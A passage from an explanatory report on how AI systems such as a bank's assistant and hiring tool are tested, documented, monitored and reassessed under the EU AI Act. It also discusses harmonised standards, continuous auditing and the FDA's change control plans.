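| The bank did not choose a lucky result | Plan from March, numbered runs, staff timesheets | Somebody may have read other samples without recording them |
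| The result applies to the current assistant | Version log, monthly scores | 98% in April and May and 93.5% in June also average 96.5% |
| "Correct" covers what matters | Requirement agreed with the provider | A wrong loan rate counts no more than a wrong opening time |

The objection to the labels is probably the most serious, because reviewers could easily miss one in five wrong answers. The bank can test for this by mixing answers with known errors into the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch. The bank can't answer the objection about loan rates with records, because that objection concerns the requirement itself.

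## Using test records in conformity assessment

The bank and its provider can decide how much a wrong loan rate should count. Providers of high-risk AI systems will have less freedom, because the EU's AI Act specifies which properties they must test and which records they must keep. An assistant that only answers questions about accounts and cards is probably not high-risk, and its provider mainly has to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system. The bank's hiring tool is high-risk because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, along with credit scoring and several others. Suppose the bank operates in the EU and bought the tool from a software company, which built it on an LLM rented from a third company.

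These duties have not started. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. Standards and national authorities were behind schedule. A hiring tool lawfully on sale before December 2027, and further copies of the same type and model, stay exempt until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

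### Who produces, keeps and inspects each record

In the table, "authority" means the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules on products already on sale. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess products.

| Record | Who produces it | Who keeps it | Who may inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management file | Provider | Provider, for 10 years with the technical documentation | Authority; notified body, if one takes part |
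| Technical documentation, including test reports | Provider, before sale | Provider, for 10 years after the system goes on sale | Authority; notified body, if one takes part |
| Automatic logs | The system | Provider or deployer, whoever controls them, for at least six months | Authority, on request |
| Declared accuracy | Provider | Provider and deployer, in the instructions for use | Deployer; authority |
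| Quality management documents | Provider | Provider, for 10 years | Authority; notified body, if one takes part |
| Declaration of conformity | Provider | Provider, for 10 years | Authority |
| Monitoring data | Provider, partly from deployers | Provider; the Act sets no fixed period | Authority |

Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to test the tool against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the tool's purpose. A provider that chose its metric after seeing the scores would break this rule. But the Act lets the provider choose the metric, the threshold and the confidence level. After release, the provider must use its monitoring data to look for risks it missed.

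The technical documentation must describe the test data and metrics, and give the tool's accuracy for the particular groups of people it will be used on. It must also contain the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed. "All" presumably includes reports of failed tests, but the Act does not require hashes or outside timestamps that would help an assessor notice a missing report. Smaller companies may use a simplified documentation form, which notified bodies must accept.

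The tool must automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation, but for most systems the Act does not list the items to store. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for measuring bias. In the earlier hiring example, it could take ten months of applications to show that the gap between men and women was not due to chance, and by then the bank may have deleted the first four months of logs.

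Under Article 15, the instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Act also requires the level of accuracy to be "appropriate", which a correct declaration does not establish. If a tool finds 60% of qualified applicants, as declared, an authority could still decide that 60% is not appropriate when the tool affects people's careers.

The company that rents out the LLM holds some of the evidence. The Act requires a written agreement in which that company specifies the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. The European Union's 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The provider should use the agreement to secure notice of model updates so that it can document version changes.

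Authorities can demand the documentation and the test data, and in some cases the source code. A national authority would do this for the bank's hiring tool. If the company that developed the LLM also sold the hiring tool, the Commission's AI Office would be in charge instead. The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, order a company to retain data, and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

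An equality body that suspects discrimination can get the records too, but it has to ask the market surveillance authority, which obtains them from the provider or the bank if necessary. Rejected applicants have no such access. They can ask the bank to explain the tool's role in their own case, but the explanation will rarely show whether the tool treats women worse than men.

### Who carries out the assessment

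The provider of a hiring tool assesses its own product. It must check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that the technical documentation shows compliance, and that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. ISO/IEC calls this first-party assessment, so nobody independent has to look at the test records before the tool goes on sale.

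Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as those for remote identification, may need assessment by a notified body. The body can examine the provider's test data and must run its own tests if the provider's do not convince it. After issuing a certificate, it carries out periodic audits and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements. Certificates last at most four years for these systems and five for AI in regulated products.

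AI in regulated products follows the conformity assessment procedure in the law that governs the product. Some of these laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. If the product contains AI, manufacturers may do this only if they have also applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the Act's technical requirements. If there is no standard on accuracy, a manufacturer may therefore have to hire a notified body.

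There may not be enough assessment bodies with the right skills. Bodies approved under the product laws may also assess AI for a transitional period, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product duties start. Generative and agentic AI have separate codes in the approval system, so a body with expertise in lifts does not automatically qualify to assess an AI agent.

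For self-assessed tools, much depends on what authorities do after the sale. New York City's experience with bias audits gives some reason for concern, because the city relied mainly on complaints and found few violations.

### What the presumption of conformity does

A harmonised standard gains legal effect after the Commission requests it, European standards organisations draft it, and the Commission reviews it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. In a reply published by the European Ombudsman, the Commission described this process and said that manufacturers who rely on a cited standard are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law.

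That wording is a little too strong for the AI Act. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, and it is rebuttable, so an authority with evidence that a tool breaks the rules can act against it. Even a fully compliant system can face restrictions if it puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. The presumption spares the provider from having to defend its method and gives an assessor a fixed text to compare the records with.

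EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to reach this stage. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, gives 12 July 2026 as the date of its adoption and 14 October as the date of its citation by Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

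CEN and CENELEC, which drafted EN 18286, write in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that the standard helps providers show conformity, especially with Article 17. That article requires a quality management system with written procedures for testing, data management, monitoring and incident reporting, among other things. The provider must also decide how often to test.

Article 40 grants the presumption of conformity for the technical requirements on high-risk systems, such as accuracy and logging, but the Act covers quality management in a different section. The 2026 amendments refer to a presumption for both sections, so lawmakers seem to think it extends to quality management.

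Following EN 18286 supports a provider's claim that it has a sound procedure for finding and handling poor test results, but it gives no presumption that the tool being tested is accurate or fair. For example, a provider could follow the standard perfectly, test its hiring tool every month, record every result, and find each time that the tool misses half of the qualified women.

### Which standards set methods and which set thresholds

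The European Commission first asked for the standards in 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, according to a later Commission request. In October 2025, with the work far behind schedule, the standards bodies adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures. One measure allowed them to publish a standard after a favourable vote on the public draft, without the usual final vote.

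A year later, EN 18286 was still the only one with a citation. The table shows where the main subjects stood then.

| Subject | Standard | Legal effect under the AI Act | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 | Procedures |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | None yet; in preparation | Methods for measuring and managing bias |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | None yet; in preparation | Methods for choosing and measuring metrics |
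| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | None yet; in preparation | Recording requirements |
| AI testing | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | None; international specification | Methods for planning and running tests |
| Conformity assessment | European framework | None yet; in preparation | Procedures for assessors |

If Bisconti and Galisai are right about general standards, these standards are unlikely to supply a threshold such as 95%, so it has to come from the sector's own rules, the contract, or the provider's risk analysis. An assessor who reads that a tool "meets the standard on accuracy" should therefore ask who chose the threshold and why.

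International standards can still help a provider in the meantime. ISO/IEC TS 4213, for example, describes how to measure the performance of classifiers. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out a management system for organisations that develop or use AI, and independent bodies certify organisations against it. But this certification covers an organisation's processes rather than the performance of any one tool, and it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

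Even without a threshold, the choice of method can decide the result. As the hiring example with unequal base rates showed, a tool can be well calibrated for both groups and still miss far more qualified people in one of them. A bias standard that favoured one metric would settle part of a political question, so it matters who drafts the standard and whose objections they hear. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

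### Monitoring after sale

Continuous evaluation has its clearest legal role under Article 72 of the AI Act, which requires providers to collect performance data after sale. According to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, providers must collect this data "actively and systematically", and it must let them evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's technical requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

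The article sets no metric, sample size or frequency, and says only that the monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Still, a provider that only waited for complaints would have trouble calling its monitoring active and systematic. A recruiter could easily miss that the hiring tool selects 22% of women and 30% of men, though they would notice if it rejected everybody.

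Output scores also cover only some of the requirements. They can show whether the tool is still accurate and help to show whether it is biased. They provide little evidence of whether recruiters can overrule the tool in practice, which falls under the Act's rules on human oversight. Assessing that requires watching recruiters at work or checking how often they depart from the tool's recommendations.

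Each provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The Commission originally had to issue a binding template for the plan. In 2026 the European Union replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, so that providers can adapt the plan to their own organisation. Both are due by 2 September 2027, which leaves providers three months before the first duties start. Without a binding template, records from different providers may be harder to compare.

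The monitoring guide from Spain's AESIA predates these changes and is not binding, but the way it divides work between provider and deployer still fits the amended article. A plan along these lines for the bank's hiring tool could look as follows.

| Check | Data | Interval | Reason to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by sex | Monthly totals from the bank | Every quarter, using the past 12 months | Impact ratio below 0.8 and a gap too large for chance |
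| Qualified people rejected | Random sample of rejected applications, which recruiters assess without seeing the tool's result | Every six months | More missed than the declared accuracy implies, allowing for chance |
| Effect of updates | Fixed set of applications with agreed results | After each new version | Drop larger than the agreed limit |
| Incidents and odd behaviour | Reports from the bank | On arrival | Any credible report |

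The first three checks go beyond what the bank would notice by itself. They depend on the bank's cooperation, because the provider does not see whom the bank interviews. The contract should therefore require the bank to supply the totals and the sample.

A test result can also start a legal deadline. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction that leads to a breach of fundamental-rights law, such as discrimination. The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a probable link to its system, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. An impact ratio of 0.73 does not prove discrimination, so somebody has to judge when a suspicious result should be treated as an incident. The record should show who made that judgement and on what date.

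### Periodic audits and continuous auditing

If an auditor visits once a year and faults start at random times, a fault is six months old on average when the auditor arrives. Suppose the failure rate of the bank's assistant rises from 5% to 10%. At 100,000 answers a month, customers would receive about 30,000 extra wrong answers before the audit. If reviewers read 200 answers a month and used the gentler of the two bets described earlier, starting with fresh stakes, they would detect the change after about 160 answers on average. That would take less than a month, and customers would receive about 4,000 extra wrong answers in that time.

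The German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS has designed an assessment process around this idea. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, or CABCA, works like this:

1. The organisation identifies the risks of its machine-learning system.
2. It turns them into defined quality requirements and builds these into the system.
3. Software collects evidence throughout development and use, including datasets, model parameters, performance metrics and robustness results.
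4. A common interface puts the evidence into a standard form and passes it to outside auditors.
5. The auditors compare it with the requirements and report to a governing authority.
6. The authority issues the certificate or revokes it.

CABCA's first phase sets up the monitoring, and automated assessment then runs continuously. Fraunhofer FOKUS contrasts this with traditional audits every six to twelve months, which leave long periods without checks. The argument is sound for faults the software can measure. But the description reports no trial, so it offers no evidence yet of how many faults CABCA finds, how many false alarms it raises or what it costs.

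Continuous evaluation could take considerable work. At three minutes an answer, labelling 200 answers a month takes 120 hours a year, while labelling a single yearly sample of 1,000 takes 50. The organisation also has to build the interface and maintain it through every change to the system. For a tool with few users, continuous collection may not even produce results sooner. The hiring tool needs ten months of applicants before the gap between men and women becomes clear, however often the software recalculates it.

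Independence is a harder problem. The auditors are outsiders, but their evidence reaches them through the organisation's own systems. If the software skips some conversations, the data they receive will still look complete. They would need to test the collection from time to time, for instance by submitting their own questions in different forms and checking that these appear in the data. An auditor who also helped to define the requirements would partly be assessing their own work.

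The most fundamental objection is that a score cannot express a legal judgement. Whether accuracy is "appropriate" depends on how much harm errors do and on what other tools achieve, and the test data include neither. The best reply is that people can make this judgement once, when they set the threshold, and software can then check results against it. This works reasonably well for accuracy, but badly for human oversight or for deciding whether a difference between groups is justified.

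Automatic revocation would also make no allowance for chance. If an assistant lost its certificate after one failed monthly test, even the one with a true accuracy of 96.5% would probably lose it within a year. In CABCA an authority decides whether to revoke, so it can wait for stronger evidence or ask for an explanation. GOVLLM similarly sends individual outputs to a person when its judges disagree about them.

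CABCA would fit the AI Act best as a supplement. A notified body could use the data between its periodic audits. For the hiring tool, the Act provides for no outside certificate to revoke, but the provider could use the same process for its own monitoring, or the bank could require it in the contract.

### When a change requires a new assessment

Under the Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change after release that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the technical requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

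| Event | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The provider corrects a spelling mistake on the results page | No |
| The provider switches to another LLM without having planned for it, and the tool now misses more qualified women | Yes |
| The provider makes a switch that it planned and tested as described in the first assessment | No |
| The bank adapts the tool to choose employees for promotion, although the instructions cover only recruitment | Yes, and the bank takes on the provider's duties |
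| Applicants with unfamiliar foreign qualifications start to apply | No, because the tool has not changed |

The last case shows why reassessment cannot replace monitoring. The tool may become less accurate for the new applicants without any change to its software. The provider then has to correct the problem, and changing the tool to do so may require a new assessment.

Changes that might affect compliance are the difficult cases. A new LLM could raise overall accuracy and still perform worse for one group. The provider of a hiring tool decides for itself whether such a change affects compliance, and the obvious evidence is a paired test of the old and new versions, large enough to rule out a serious decline in performance for any group.

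If the bank adapted its ordinary assistant to rank job applicants, the assistant would become a high-risk system and the bank would become its provider. The software company would then have to supply technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. These duties, which the European Union spelled out in 2026, do not apply if the company clearly stated beforehand that nobody should turn the assistant into a high-risk system, so the bank should read the terms before adapting it.

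A different test applies to tools that were on sale before December 2027. They come under the Act after a "significant" change in their design, a term that differs from "substantial modification". A provider could postpone compliance by leaving an old design unchanged, but this is difficult if the tool uses a rented LLM, which the supplier may update or withdraw.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

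The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem with medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer must normally submit a device again after a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for certain changes as part of its decision on the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan.

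The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which became final in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining the model on images from a new type of scanner.
- **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The tests have acceptance criteria that the manufacturer sets beforehand.
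- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The device has to stay within its intended use. If a new version fails the tests, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan. Changes that the plan does not cover follow the usual rules.

Such a plan would also suit the bank's hiring tool. Suppose the provider plans to replace the LLM with newer versions only if the share of qualified women the tool selects falls by no more than two percentage points. It runs the old and new versions on 1,000 stored applications from qualified women. The new version rejects 30 women whom the old one selected and selects 28 whom the old one rejected. The measured drop is 0.2 points, and its one-sided 95% upper bound is about 1.5 points, which is within the limit, so the update passes. With only 250 applications,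 if eight women were newly rejected and seven newly selected, the upper bound would be about 2.9 points and the update would fail. The plan should therefore set the number of applications as well as the limit, and require the same test for men and for any other group with enough data.

Under the AI Act, changes that the provider foresaw in the first conformity assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This rule is explicit for systems that continue to learn after release. The provider has to describe the planned changes in the technical documentation, with the relevant test reports, and mention them in the instructions for use.

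The main difference is who approves the plan. The FDA reviews the proposed changes and tests before it authorises them. For a hiring tool in the EU, the provider writes and approves the plan, then decides whether each update has met it. An authority may not read the plan until something has gone wrong. The bank can protect itself by asking for the plan before it signs the contract and requiring the test results for each update.
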